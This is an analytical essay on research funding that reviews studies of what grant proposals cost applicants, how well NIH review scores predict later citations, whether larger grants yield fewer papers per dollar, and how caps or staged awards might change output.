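Pollitt and colleagues surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members in four schemes run by two UK research councils in 2022 and 2023. The median lead applicant spent 25 days on a proposal. The average application cost £24,445 in people's time, or about 3% of the £849,030 requested. Only 23% of applications succeeded, so there were more than four applications for each award, and the total cost came to 13% of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89% of that cost. Only 11% of those surveyed responded, and the total excludes the funder's own running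 costs, which are around 3% of UKRI's budget.

An older Australian survey produced a similar figure. Herbert and colleagues (2013) found that a new proposal to the Australian health research funder took an average of 38 days and a resubmitted one took 28, according to *Can't We Do Better?*, a study of proposal writing in Austria. Pollitt and colleagues cite the same survey as estimating that applicants' time alone cost 14% of the funding.

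American estimates per proposal are lower. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists and found that the average proposal took its lead investigator 116 hours and the co-investigators another 55. Most of these figures rely on memory, but *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It* reports 80 to 100 hours per proposal, based on a time log its author kept.

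These costs are far below what the simplest contest model predicts if an award is worth its face value to the applicant. At a success rate of 23%, the model predicts total effort worth about 77% of the awards' value to the winners, but UK applicants' costs were about 12% of the money awarded. The two figures would agree if winning were worth only about 15% of the award's face value to the applicant. That may be roughly right, since a grant mostly pays for staff and equipment. Alternatively, the model may exaggerate how hard people compete.

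Effort also seems to rise more slowly than the size of the award. In the UK survey, applicants to a medical development scheme requested £1.67 million on average, and each application cost £35,776. For standard engineering and physical science grants, the average request was £677,007 and each application cost £23,558. The medical requests were about 2.5 times as large, but the applications cost only about 1.5 times as much. The schemes differ in other ways, but this comparison does not support the prediction that doubling an award doubles the effort.

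Competitions for small awards can take up a lot of applicants' time even when the form is short. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian scheme for health services research in which applicants spent about seven days on each proposal. In the first round of 2012, the 74 eligible applicants spent a total of about 500 days competing for AU$275,000, or one day for every AU$550. A year later, only 34 eligible applicants competed for AU$300,000, which was more than AU$1,200 for each day spent. The total time fell because fewer people applied, while the time per proposal hardly changed.

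National assessments of whole universities seem to cost less than grant competitions. Pollitt and colleagues cite estimates that the UK's 2014 assessment cost 2.4% of the money allocated through it, and that the 2021 assessment cost 3–4%. This is an advantage of block grants based on such assessments, although an assessment serves a different purpose from a competition between projects.

### Does time spent on proposals come out of research?

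An hour spent on a proposal reduces research output only if the applicant would otherwise have spent it on research. To examine this, Myers surveyed professors at about 150 American universities and used answers from 2,640 who expected to do at least some fundraising. Over the next five years, they expected to spend about 7 hours a week, or 15% of their working time, on proposals and related work, and about 20 hours a week on research.

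To measure competition, Myers calculated how much grant money other scientists in the same field expected to win per hour of fundraising. A low return suggests hard competition. After controlling for other differences, he found that scientists in fields where the return was one standard deviation lower planned to spend roughly 10% less time on fundraising. The simple contest model also predicts that when more people compete, each applicant does less but total effort rises, so the field as a whole can still waste more time.

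Myers then compared scientists who expected to win similar amounts of money. Those who planned 10% more fundraising expected to do between 0.8% less and 0.2% more research, depending on the method. None of these estimates was statistically different from zero. By contrast, 10% more time on teaching, administration and other duties was associated with about 2.8% less research.

This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that proposals take less time from research than critics assume. Only 3% of the professors invited completed the survey, and they forecast their time rather than recording it. An alternative set of estimates, in hours instead of percentages, did show that an extra hour of fundraising went with five to seven minutes less research, compared with about 20 minutes less for an extra hour of other duties. When Myers used competition in the field as an instrumental variable in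 those estimates, the results were too imprecise to show whether fundraising and other duties differed in their effect on research time.

### Research done while applying

Some fundraising is itself research, which is one reason it might not reduce research. Myers cites a 2018 survey by Schneider in which American scientists competing for federal grants said that about 38% of their proposal time contributed directly to their scholarship. He thinks the true share may be higher, because people answering a survey about the burden of applications have a reason to understate it.

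The UK data make 38% look plausible. Pollitt and colleagues found that applicants spent 14% of their time on background reading and preliminary data analysis and 14% on research design. They spent another 30% writing the scientific case, and part of that presumably helped the research too. In the same survey, 80% of applicants reported some benefit to their scientific thinking and 85% said that applying helped them develop new collaborations. But nearly half of the 63 people who wrote comments about benefits said there were none apart from the possible funding.

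*The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, by Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, examines whether applicants later do more research, which survey answers can't show. It covers 775 scientists who applied to SINERGIA, a Swiss programme for collaborative research, between 2008 and 2012. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin compared each applicant with a similar scientist who hadn't applied, in the five years before and after the application. They estimate that applying led scientists to publish 43% more papers, in slightly more prominent journals, and made them more likely to write papers with their co-applicants. Winning the grant made further joint papers more likely but had no statistically significant effect on a scientist's total output.

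The gain is probably smaller than 43%. Applicants averaged 32.5 papers before applying and 37.6 afterwards, while the comparison group stayed at about 30.5, which implies a gain of about 16%. The 43% estimate comes from an analysis of logarithms, which gives more weight to scientists with few papers. The applicants' papers also received 33% fewer citations each, so even with 43% more papers, total citations hardly changed. Ayoubi and colleagues think citations per paper fell because applicants moved into fields where they weren't yet well known.

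Applicants may also have differed from the comparison group in ways that publication records don't show. A scientist who has just had a good idea is more likely to apply, and would probably have published more even without applying. Ayoubi and colleagues accept that this could make their estimates too large. They add that SINERGIA applications require little paperwork, so applicants spend a larger share of their effort on the science than they would in a typical application.

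If losing applicants benefit from applying, studies that compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost will miss part of what a programme achieves, because both groups gained. But if winners in the Swiss study did no better than losers, the money itself added little to the winners' output.

### Counting 38% of the effort as useful

In the example with ten applicants and a $500,000 prize, suppose that 38% of the effort is research worth exactly what it cost. The waste then depends on whether applicants think about this benefit when they decide how hard to work. If they ignore it, they still spend $450,000, of which $171,000 is useful and $279,000 is wasted. If they take it fully into account, a dollar of effort costs them only 62 cents, so they spend more:

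| | Total effort | Useful | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort is useful | $450,000 | $0 | $450,000 |
| 38% is useful and applicants ignore it | $450,000 | $171,000 | $279,000 |
| 38% is useful and applicants count it | $725,806 | $275,806 | $450,000 |

The waste in the last row is the same as if none of the effort had been useful. In Gross and Bergstrom's formulas, a larger k also makes researchers work harder on their proposals but leaves the waste unchanged. Applicants probably care much more about improving their own ideas than about how those ideas help other people, so the waste should fall between $279,000 and $450,000.

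Myers argues that useful effort may be worth much more to society than it costs the scientist. In the simple contest, applying does more good than harm if a dollar of effort produces, on average, more than a dollar of social value. If only 38% of the effort is useful, each dollar of useful effort must produce at least $2.60 of social value. That seems possible for good research, but scientists who write proposals instead of doing other research give up work that would have been just as valuable. The argument therefore works only if most of the time spent on proposals would otherwise have gone to something other than research, as Myers's survey tentatively suggests.

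Aghion and colleagues may therefore be right that a larger pot helps universities use their other money better, even if the competitions themselves waste time. They suspected that preparing projects improves research skills, and the 38% figure and the Swiss results make that more believable. Neither shows that the skills carry over to money that a university didn't compete for, but even a small improvement there could make up for the waste. If the ten applicants' laboratories each spent another $1 million on research, getting 2.8% more from that money would make up for $279,000 of waste, and getting 4.5% more would make up for $450,000. The units of the patent estimates are too unclear to show whether the real improvement is that big.

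Their result also concerns the total pot, and a larger pot doesn't have to mean more waste. In the illustration with perfect reviewers, funding a larger share of the same researchers reduces the waste per project, while making researchers' jobs depend on grants increases it. A government that pays for a larger pot by cutting block grants does both, so the effect on wasted time depends on how many more researchers it can fund and how much more they need to win.

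## Does competitive review pick the most productive projects?

Competitive review is worth its cost only if it selects better work than a cheaper method would, such as a quick screen or a look at applicants' publication lists. At NIH, projects with better review scores later receive more citations, but the link is weak. A tight budget puts the cut-off among strong proposals, where the link is hard to detect. The 2009 stimulus funded projects that had missed the cut-off, and they did somewhat worse than regular projects in a large comparison and about as well in a smaller one.

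### Review scores and later citations

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, tested whether reviewers learn anything from a proposal that they couldn't learn from the applicant's CV. They studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each had a percentile score ranking it against other proposals from the same panel, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). NIH mostly funds proposals in order of score until the money runs out, so the funded grants had good scores, averaging 14.2 with a standard deviation of 10.2. Li and Agha left out rejected proposals because a grant can itself raise output, which would make reviewers look good even if they had chosen at random.

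Grants with scores one standard deviation worse produced 19.6% fewer citations and 8.8% fewer papers than other grants from the same panel and year. After Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' earlier publications, career stage, previous grants and institution, the differences were still 14.8% and 7.3%. So a funder that ranked applicants by CV alone would lose most of the information the scores provide about later output, although no set of controls can capture everything about a scientist's reputation.

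The scores were best at predicting exceptional papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations, but only 16.0% fewer in the top 5%. Most of the difference in top-0.1% papers was among grants with the best scores. Grants scored near 0 produced about 0.05 more of these papers each than grants scored near 10, roughly as many as an average grant produces in total. There was almost no difference between scores of 20 and 30.

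About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, and NIH had almost certainly funded them ahead of applications with better scores. They did better than expected from their scores. Staff who make rare exceptions may therefore know something the panel missed, though these cases are few and unusual.

### Ranking the strongest proposals

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now funds few proposals with worse scores. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. In a random pair of grants, one with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of 0, 17%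 produced no citations. Grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, but they found no such advantage for scores between 3 and 20.

The two studies' numbers are almost the same, even though the studies seem to contradict each other. Grants in Li and Agha's sample received 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. Before any adjustment, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations, or about 54. Because grants differ by hundreds of citations, a gap of 54 accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The gap still matters to an agency that makes thousands of awards, because it changes the average, but it is little help in deciding between two particular applicants.

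Fang and colleagues also estimated that each extra point went with 9.6 fewer citations across the whole range up to 20. Some readers have overstated the reanalysis by overlooking this slope. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), for example, describes it as showing essentially no signal between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. With roughly 4,900 grants at each score, chance alone would make the averages for neighbouring scores differ by about 12 citations, so comparing neighbours would usually miss a real difference of 9.6. The slope is probably steeper among the very best scores and gentler after that, as Li and Agha found, but the gentler part may not be flat.

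Fang and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found no link between scores and productivity. One covered just over 400 grant renewals, so it could have missed a correlation this weak. The other covered 1,492 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, so its result is harder to dismiss.

### Why a low success rate makes mistakes more likely

Suppose a panel reviews 120 proposals, of which 12 are excellent, 36 are good and 72 are weak. On a scale where higher is better, they deserve scores of 4, 3 and 1. The panel's scores are equally likely to be correct, one point too high or one point too low, which gives the following results:

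| Panel's score | Excellent | Good | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

At a success rate of 40%, the funder makes 48 awards. It funds all 36 proposals that scored 3 or more and picks another 12 at random from those that scored 2. It funds all 12 excellent proposals and, on average, 28 good ones and 8 weak ones, so an average of 40 of the 48 awards go to proposals that a perfect panel would have chosen.

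At a success rate of 10%, it makes only 12 awards. Four go to the proposals that scored 5, and eight go to a random half of those that scored 4. On average, the winners are six excellent proposals and six good ones. Half the awards now go to the wrong proposals, although the reviewers are as accurate as before.

In this example, the scores separate good work from weak work, and proposals with the top score are clearly better than the rest, but those that scored 4 are no better on average than those that scored 3. With these data, Li and Agha would find that better scores predict better research, while Fang and colleagues would find that scores hardly predict quality within the upper group. The exact tie between 3 and 4 comes from the numbers chosen for the example. With smoother scoring errors, proposals that scored 4 would be slightly better on average.

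The harm from these mistakes depends on how much better the excellent projects are. If an excellent project is worth 10, a good one 3 and a weak one 1, the panel loses 7% of the possible value at a success rate of 40% and 35% at a success rate of 10%. At 10%, its 12 choices are still worth 78 in total, compared with 53 for 12 drawn at random from the 48 proposals it would have funded at 40%. An imprecise ranking can therefore still be useful, though real scores near the top may be much noisier than the ones assumed here.

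Data on reviewer agreement also fit this explanation. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024) describes seven earlier studies in which agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Several had looked only at the best applications, such as the top 18%. Researchers who analysed the full range of applications from two other sources found agreement of about 0.6 or more. Neither Li and Agha nor Fang and colleagues had data on rejected proposals, so both studies may understate how well reviewers weed out poor ones.

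### Is the ranking worth its cost?

Li and Agha did not count the cost of review, but their estimates allow a rough comparison. Suppose NIH can fund 10% of proposals. The best-scored 10% have an average percentile score of about 5, compared with about 10 if NIH draws the same number at random from the best-scored 20%. On Li and Agha's estimates, that five-point improvement brings about 11% more citations, or 8% after adjusting for applicants' records. The gain could be larger if the link between scores and citations is steepest among the best-scored proposals.

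In the British survey by Pollitt and colleagues, the time of reviewers and panel members cost only about 1.4% of the money awarded. A gain of 8% to 11% easily covers that, but it's less clear whether it also covers the applicants' time, which made up most of the cost. If competing for the top 10% instead of the top 20% makes applicants do extra work worth more than 8% to 11% of the awards, the finer ranking costs more than it brings in. This comparison combines British costs with American citations, so it is only a rough guide to scale.

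### Projects that missed the cut-off in 2009

The 2009 stimulus package gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used part of it to fund proposals that reviewers had judged worthy but that it hadn't been able to afford. Almost all these applicants had applied before they could have known about the extra money. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared 2,790 of these stimulus projects with 9,866 that NIH had funded from its regular budget under the same calls.

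Park and colleagues compared citations to each project's most cited paper and found that stimulus projects received 13.8% fewer citations per dollar than regular projects. Stimulus projects were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5% of the sample, although they were no more likely to publish nothing. Most of the gap in citations per dollar came from R01 grants. Among smaller grants for pilot and exploratory work, there was little sign that NIH had picked the better projects first, perhaps because such work is harder to judge in advance.

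This comes close to measuring the marginal effect directly, since the stimulus projects are what NIH funded with its next dollars. The fall of about 14% suggests that NIH could have funded many more projects without a collapse in quality, but it doesn't show how the remaining rejected proposals would have done.

Park and colleagues had no review scores, so they couldn't compare projects just above and below the cut-off. The regular group includes the best proposals NIH received, which makes the gap wider than it would be at the cut-off. The gap almost disappeared after they adjusted for features such as team size, recent grants and the institution's record, and they suggest NIH may have little insight beyond these. But they measured team size by counting the people named on a project's papers. A project that publishes more will usually have more authors, so adjusting for team size may remove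 part of the difference they were trying to explain. Li and Agha's controls used only information from before the award, so their evidence on this point is stronger.

Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, compared 165 stimulus grants with 458 regular ones at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar. With citations adjusted for each paper's subject, type and year, the median impact per $1 million was 2.15 for stimulus grants and 2.03 for regular grants, a difference easily explained by chance. But results varied so much within each group that a study of this size could easily have missed a gap of 14%. The stimulus grants were also shorter and smaller, with a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million. If smaller grants generally yield more per dollar, that advantage could have hidden a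 difference in the quality of the projects.

### How noisy reviews attract applications

Reviewers' mistakes also affect who applies. People who expect to lose may not apply, but Adda and Ottaviani show in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (2024) that less accurate reviews give people with weaker projects a better chance of winning, so more of them apply.

The effect is stronger when a funder divides its budget among fields in proportion to applications:

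field's budget = total budget × field's applications ÷ all applications.

The European Research Council uses this formula. NIH gets much the same result by converting each panel's scores to percentiles and funding the same top percentage from each panel. It began using percentiles in 1988 to stop panels from inflating their scores.

Suppose a funder divides 80 grants between mathematics and history in proportion to applications. Each field has 200 applicants, so each gets 40 grants. Reviews in mathematics then become more accurate, and 80 mathematicians with weaker projects stop applying. Mathematics now has 120 of the 320 applications and gets 30 grants, while history gets 50. Mathematics has lost ten grants even though its researchers are as good as before and its reviewers are better at choosing projects. Some mathematicians who would have won those grants may now stop applying too, which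 would reduce the field's budget again. Carnehl and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which everyone can predict the reviewers' decisions and the process continues until nobody in the field applies.

The formula therefore tends to move money away from the fields where reviewers can best identify good projects. It is likely to favour fields without a shared view of what good work looks like, which may include AI safety.

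Adda and Ottaviani tested the prediction with a 2014 reform at the European Research Council. The council began to apply the formula across all panels at once, instead of separately within the life sciences, the physical sciences and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities. Funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%. Adda and Ottaviani estimate that when evaluation in a field is one standard deviation noisier, its applications and budget share are 0.4 standard deviations higher.

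That supports the model, but the shift in funding wasn't necessarily wasteful. The old division between domains may have been no better, and some fields may have applied more because they had fewer other sources of money. Proportional funding also has the advantages of leaving little room for political interference and responding to demand, as Ottaviani (2020) notes in *Grantmaking*. A funder that dropped it would have to rely on experts to compare fields, and experts tend to favour their own.

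### Reviewer disagreement and risky research

Choosing reviewers differently may not reduce the noise much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examined whether disagreement was linked to reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, or to features of the applications and the review process. Several of these factors were linked to disagreement, but most effects were small.

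Some disagreement is useful, because reviewers with different expertise notice different things. A proposal that splits a panel may also be more ambitious than one that everybody mildly likes, but averaging can give both the same score. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that scientists typically prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree more, though less so when budgets are tight. They estimate that accounting for this preference would change marginal funding decisions for 10% of projects.

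The best recent evidence that review discourages risk comes from grant renewals. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 NIH funding periods between 1980 and 2015 and compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth on four measures:

| Sign of risk | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Results that were either outstanding or very poor | 9.5 |
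| Work that disrupted existing research | 11.1 |
| A move away from the scientist's earlier work | 6.9 |
| A topic unlike those of others in the field | 4.0 |

Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that the penalty was larger for new investigators. But novel work was more likely to be renewed, so the study doesn't support the common complaint that reviewers dislike ideas simply for being new. A project can use new methods or materials and still be fairly sure to work.

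Part of the penalty may be a normal response to failure, because Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred risk from what a grant had produced, and the reviewers who considered its renewal could see many of the same results. This is most likely to matter for the measure that includes very poor results. The measures based on a scientist's choice of topic are less affected by this problem, and they show smaller penalties. But the data include only scientists who had already won a grant, so they miss any risky proposals that reviewers rejected at the start.

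Park and colleagues concluded that NIH is not too cautious, partly because the variance in citations was 18% to 25% higher among regular projects than among stimulus projects. But if regular projects uniformly received 11% more citations, their variance would be 23% higher, because variance rises with the square of the scale. The result is therefore little evidence of NIH's attitude to risk. Li and Agha's finding that scores predict the most cited papers is better evidence that reviewers value ambitious work, though a project can lead to a famous paper without having seemed risky to the panel.

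Some penalty for risk may be right, since reviewers should turn down projects that are unlikely to succeed and would achieve little if they did. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is too large, because risky grants that won renewal went on to produce papers that patents cited more often, as one would expect if reviewers held risky work to a higher standard. Comparing only the projects that barely won renewal would give firmer evidence, because the average for risky projects can be higher even when those that barely won renewal were no better than the safe projects that barely did.

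A penalty at renewal also gives scientists a reason to avoid risk before any reviewer reads their proposals. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of Fast Grants recipients in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Lerchenmueller argued that scarce money makes leading scientists bolder because they need to stand out. But scarcity could just as easily make the head of a laboratory more cautious if the laboratory's survival depends on the next renewal.

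## Do larger or longer awards yield more per dollar?

Researchers with larger grants tend to publish more papers than those with smaller ones, but fewer per dollar. Most of this evidence compares different people, so it can't show by itself that moving money from large laboratories to small ones would raise total output. One study that followed the same scientists over time also found diminishing returns, but it covered only one, very selective university. Long awards that tolerate failure seem to encourage more ambitious research, though their output per dollar is less clear.

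### What winning a grant adds

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for standard NIH R01 grants from 1980 to 2000. They used the funding cut-off as an instrumental variable, in effect comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

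Those figures imply that an applicant would have published about 14 papers without the grant. Dividing the $1.7 million by all 15 or so of a winner's papers gives roughly $110,000 per paper, but the one additional paper cost $1.7 million.

Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that scientists who lose an NIH grant turn to other funders. Suppose a grant adds five papers compared with having no grant, and 80 out of 100 narrow losers find equivalent money elsewhere. The losers then gain four papers on average and the winners gain five, so the comparison shows a difference of one:

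measured effect = effect of a grant compared with none × share of losers left without one.

The NIH money may still have added about five papers to science, because it left the other funders free to support someone else.

Small effects are common in this kind of study. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of New Zealand's Marsden Fund in which winning was associated with 3–5% more publications a year. It also cites a study in which winners of National Science Foundation grants gained only modestly, except for young scientists, who gained more. Young scientists probably have fewer other funders to turn to, which would fit Jacob and Lefgren's explanation.

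### Grant size and output in Canada

A funder with a fixed budget also has to choose between a few large awards and many small ones. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 university researchers who won operating grants in 2002 from NSERC, Canada's research council for natural sciences and engineering. They assumed that output depends on funding as follows:

output = a × funding^b

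If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles output, so the size of the grant doesn't affect output per dollar. If b is below 1, larger grants yield less per dollar. They estimated b for four kinds of output in each of three fields:

| Output | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the best-known paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
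| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

When b is 0.40, a grant twice as large goes with 32% more papers, so two grants of the original size would produce about 52% more papers than one of double the size. Seven of the twelve estimates of b are clearly below 1, but none of the three for total citations are. A funder that cares about total citations therefore has little reason in these data to prefer small grants.

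Splitting money between two researchers was better than giving it all to one, even for producing a single outstanding paper. A researcher with twice the average funding could expect their best paper to receive 58% more citations than the best paper of one average-funded researcher, but 14% fewer than the better of two average-funded researchers' best papers. Because results vary widely from person to person, funding two people gives a funder two chances of a big success. Two small grants also yielded 20% more highly cited papers than one large grant.

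Fortin and Currie then compared each researcher's funding and output in one four-year period with the next. Researchers whose grants grew did not, on average, increase their output. Comparing the same researcher over time gives better evidence about the effect of extra money than comparing different people, though a council may raise a grant after an unusually productive spell that was going to end anyway.

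NSERC grants are small and pay mainly for running costs, not major equipment, so the results may not apply to large laboratories. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that a telescope or particle accelerator needs concentrated funding, and that small groups may lack the critical mass for researchers to learn from one another. Even at NSERC there may be a minimum useful grant, since output seemed flat below roughly $16,000–25,000 a year. Any such minimum would be higher for groups without university-paid salaries, including some recipients of AI safety grants.

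### Money per researcher in Quebec and per institution in the United States

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) covered a much wider range of funding, matching C$8.1 billion of grants from 1998 to 2012 to 12,720 researchers in Quebec. In health and the social sciences, about 20% of researchers held 80% of the money.

Using the same kind of formula, they estimated that b was well below 1 in every field. For papers, it was 0.25 in health, 0.32 in natural sciences and engineering, and 0.19 in the social sciences. Removing outliers raised those values to 0.40, 0.92 and 0.64. It also raised b for highly cited papers in natural sciences and engineering from 0.24 to 1.22, which would mean that larger grants yield more such papers per dollar.

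The estimates probably change so much partly because the full analysis includes researchers with no grants, who made up about a fifth of the sample. The analysis uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so it must give these researchers a small stand-in value. The choice of value can have a large effect on b.

Mongeon and colleagues also measured citations per paper, but this average alone doesn't show whether total impact rises more slowly than funding. Total citations are papers multiplied by citations per paper, so b for total citations is roughly the sum of b for papers and b for citations per paper. With all researchers included, the sum is below 1 in all three fields, which means total citations rise more slowly than funding. Without outliers, it is 0.68 in health, but 1.36 in the social sciences and 1.79 in natural sciences and engineering. The case for small grants is therefore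 much stronger for papers than for citations, as it was in the NSERC study.

The largest recipients published fewer papers per dollar than their colleagues. The 20 best-funded researchers in each field received 27 to 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published 5 to 19 times as many papers. But when Mongeon and colleagues looked these people up, they found that most were older researchers with important administrative jobs, including many deans and heads of department. These researchers may lend a well-known name to an application while their co-applicants do the work. Because the study divides each grant equally among its applicants, a dean's funding total would then include money that produced other people's papers.

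Wahls (2018) found a similar pattern among American institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from NIH (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?*). Prestigious institutions had 65% higher success rates and 50% larger awards, but less prestigious ones produced 65% more publications and 35% more citation impact per dollar. This suggests that the average paper from a less prestigious institution had somewhat less impact.

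### Why a falling average doesn't prove a falling marginal effect

A funder thinking of moving money between laboratories needs to compare what the last dollar adds in a large one with what it would add in a small one. In the formula used in the Canadian studies, a laboratory's marginal output per dollar is always b times its average output per dollar. If the formula is right and b is the same for everyone, a laboratory with fewer papers per dollar also gains less from its next dollar, and moving money from it to a laboratory with more papers per dollar would raise total output.

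The formula implies that a scientist with no grant produces nothing, which is plainly wrong. Suppose instead that a university pays its scientists' salaries and each would write five papers without a grant. Every $100,000 then adds two more, whatever the size of the grant:

| Grant | Papers | Papers per $100,000 | Papers added by the last $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| $200,000 | 9 | 4.5 | 2 |
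| $400,000 | 13 | 3.25 | 2 |

The average yield falls by more than half while the marginal effect stays the same, so moving money between these scientists would not change their total output. Applying the formula to the first and last rows would still give a b of about 0.45, close to two of the NSERC estimates for papers. Jacob and Lefgren's finding that unsuccessful applicants keep publishing makes it a serious possibility that those estimates reflect the same pattern.

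Differences between scientists can also bias comparisons of large and small grants. If large grants go to people who do expensive research, such as work with animals, their output per dollar will be low because of the subject, not the size of the grant. If large grants go to abler people, the comparison will make large grants look more productive than they are.

Even with diminishing returns, dividing money equally is less productive than giving more to abler scientists. If b is 0.33 and one scientist would write twice as many papers as a colleague on the same money, the most productive division gives the abler scientist about 2.8 times as much. To divide money this way, reviewers have to know who the abler scientist is, which is difficult.

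Mairesse and colleagues tried to address these problems by following 240 scientists at a small, highly selective American university from 2000 to 2010. They compared each scientist with themselves over time, which removes lasting differences in ability and subject, and used an instrumental variable to help account for recent success attracting new grants. They credited a paper to a grant only if the grant's lead scientist wrote it with a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher whom the grant supported. This rule excludes much of the work that the university would have paid for anyway, so the example in the table above is a less likely explanation of their results.

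In this preliminary paper, a 10% increase in a scientist's total funding was associated with about 3% more papers, in journals whose average impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited) was about 1% lower. Doubling the funding would yield about 26% more papers, or 16% more when weighted by impact factor. This is fairly good evidence of diminishing returns below about $1 million a year. Above that level, the results did not suggest a further fall in returns. The method misses papers that students and staff write without the lead scientist, which may be more common in large laboratories.

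How a scientist's money was divided among grants also mattered. When one grant grew, the output credited to the scientist's other grants fell, presumably because the grants compete for the scientist's time. For a scientist with two grants and a fixed total, putting more of the money into one raised both the number of papers and their average quality. Splitting the same total into a larger number of equal grants produced more papers, but their average quality was lower. So a funder who thinks each laboratory should get less money could still prefer each to hold one large grant instead of several small ones.

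### NIH's proposed cap

In 2017 NIH proposed to limit how much support one investigator could hold, but abandoned the idea after strong opposition. It returned to it in NIH's *Request for Information* (2026), which cites diminishing returns as a reason to limit each investigator to two, three or four research project grants at a time:

| Cap | Money freed | Share of project grant money | New grants it could fund |
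|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.28bn | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | $2.04bn | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 | $3.53bn | 13.3% | 5,230 |

About 1,800 fewer researchers won R01s in 2025 than in 2024, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*.

A cap of three grants per scientist would probably increase research output only modestly. It would move only 7.7% of the money, so even if that money produced 50% more in its new laboratories, total output would rise by at most about 4%. A cap of two would move more money, and data on papers per grant give it some support. In an analysis by Berg that Mairesse and colleagues describe, scientists with one NIH grant published a median of 11.5 papers and those with two published 23.5, so the second grant seemed about as productive as the first. The third and later grants each added considerably fewer than 11.5 papers. But the analysis didn't adjust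 for the size of the grants or for differences between the scientists.

Berg also found that productivity began to fall when an investigator had more than about $600,000–750,000 a year in direct costs, which exclude university overheads. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* puts total costs at about $1.50 for each dollar of direct costs, so that range is roughly $0.9–1.1 million of public money a year. A limit on the number of grants doesn't cap an investigator's total funding, because the investigator could respond by asking for bigger grants.

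Many of the nearly 3,300 people and organisations who commented saw this problem. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that 40% of commenters opposed the plan, 27% supported it and 32% had mixed views. About 750 asked for a limit on dollars instead. Others warned that a laboratory head could name a colleague as the official leader of a grant while keeping control of the work. As of August 2026, NIH had not announced a decision.

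### Awards in stages

A funder can give many small awards and then larger ones to some of the winners. Howell (2017) studied a US Department of Energy programme for small firms that does this. The first award was $150,000, and about two years later the winners could compete for another $1 million.

The small first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. It also increased patents and revenue, especially among firms that were short of money. Howell concluded that the award worked mainly by paying for prototypes, and that investors were probably not responding to the government's approval of the firm. The second award had much weaker effects, although it cost as much as six or seven first awards. On these results, the department would have done better to move money from the second stage to the first.

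The second stage may look weak partly because some of the best candidates didn't apply. They had won first-stage awards and already raised private money. The result also comes from firms that can turn to investors once they have a prototype. A university laboratory studying a basic question usually can't, so it may need the second award much more.

The US Department of Defense runs a similar programme, in which several firms research a problem, some go on to develop a product, and the department may then buy it. The number of firms and the amount a successful firm earns are separate features of the design, though people tend to group both under "more competition". Suppose each of four firms has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Eight such firms would raise this to 83%, but each might try less hard because it has more rivals. If each firm's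 chance fell to 15%, the overall chance would be 73%. Keeping four firms and offering a larger reward that raises each one's chance to 30% would give 76%. Which change is better depends on what the extra firms cost and how much of the reward the government has to pay.

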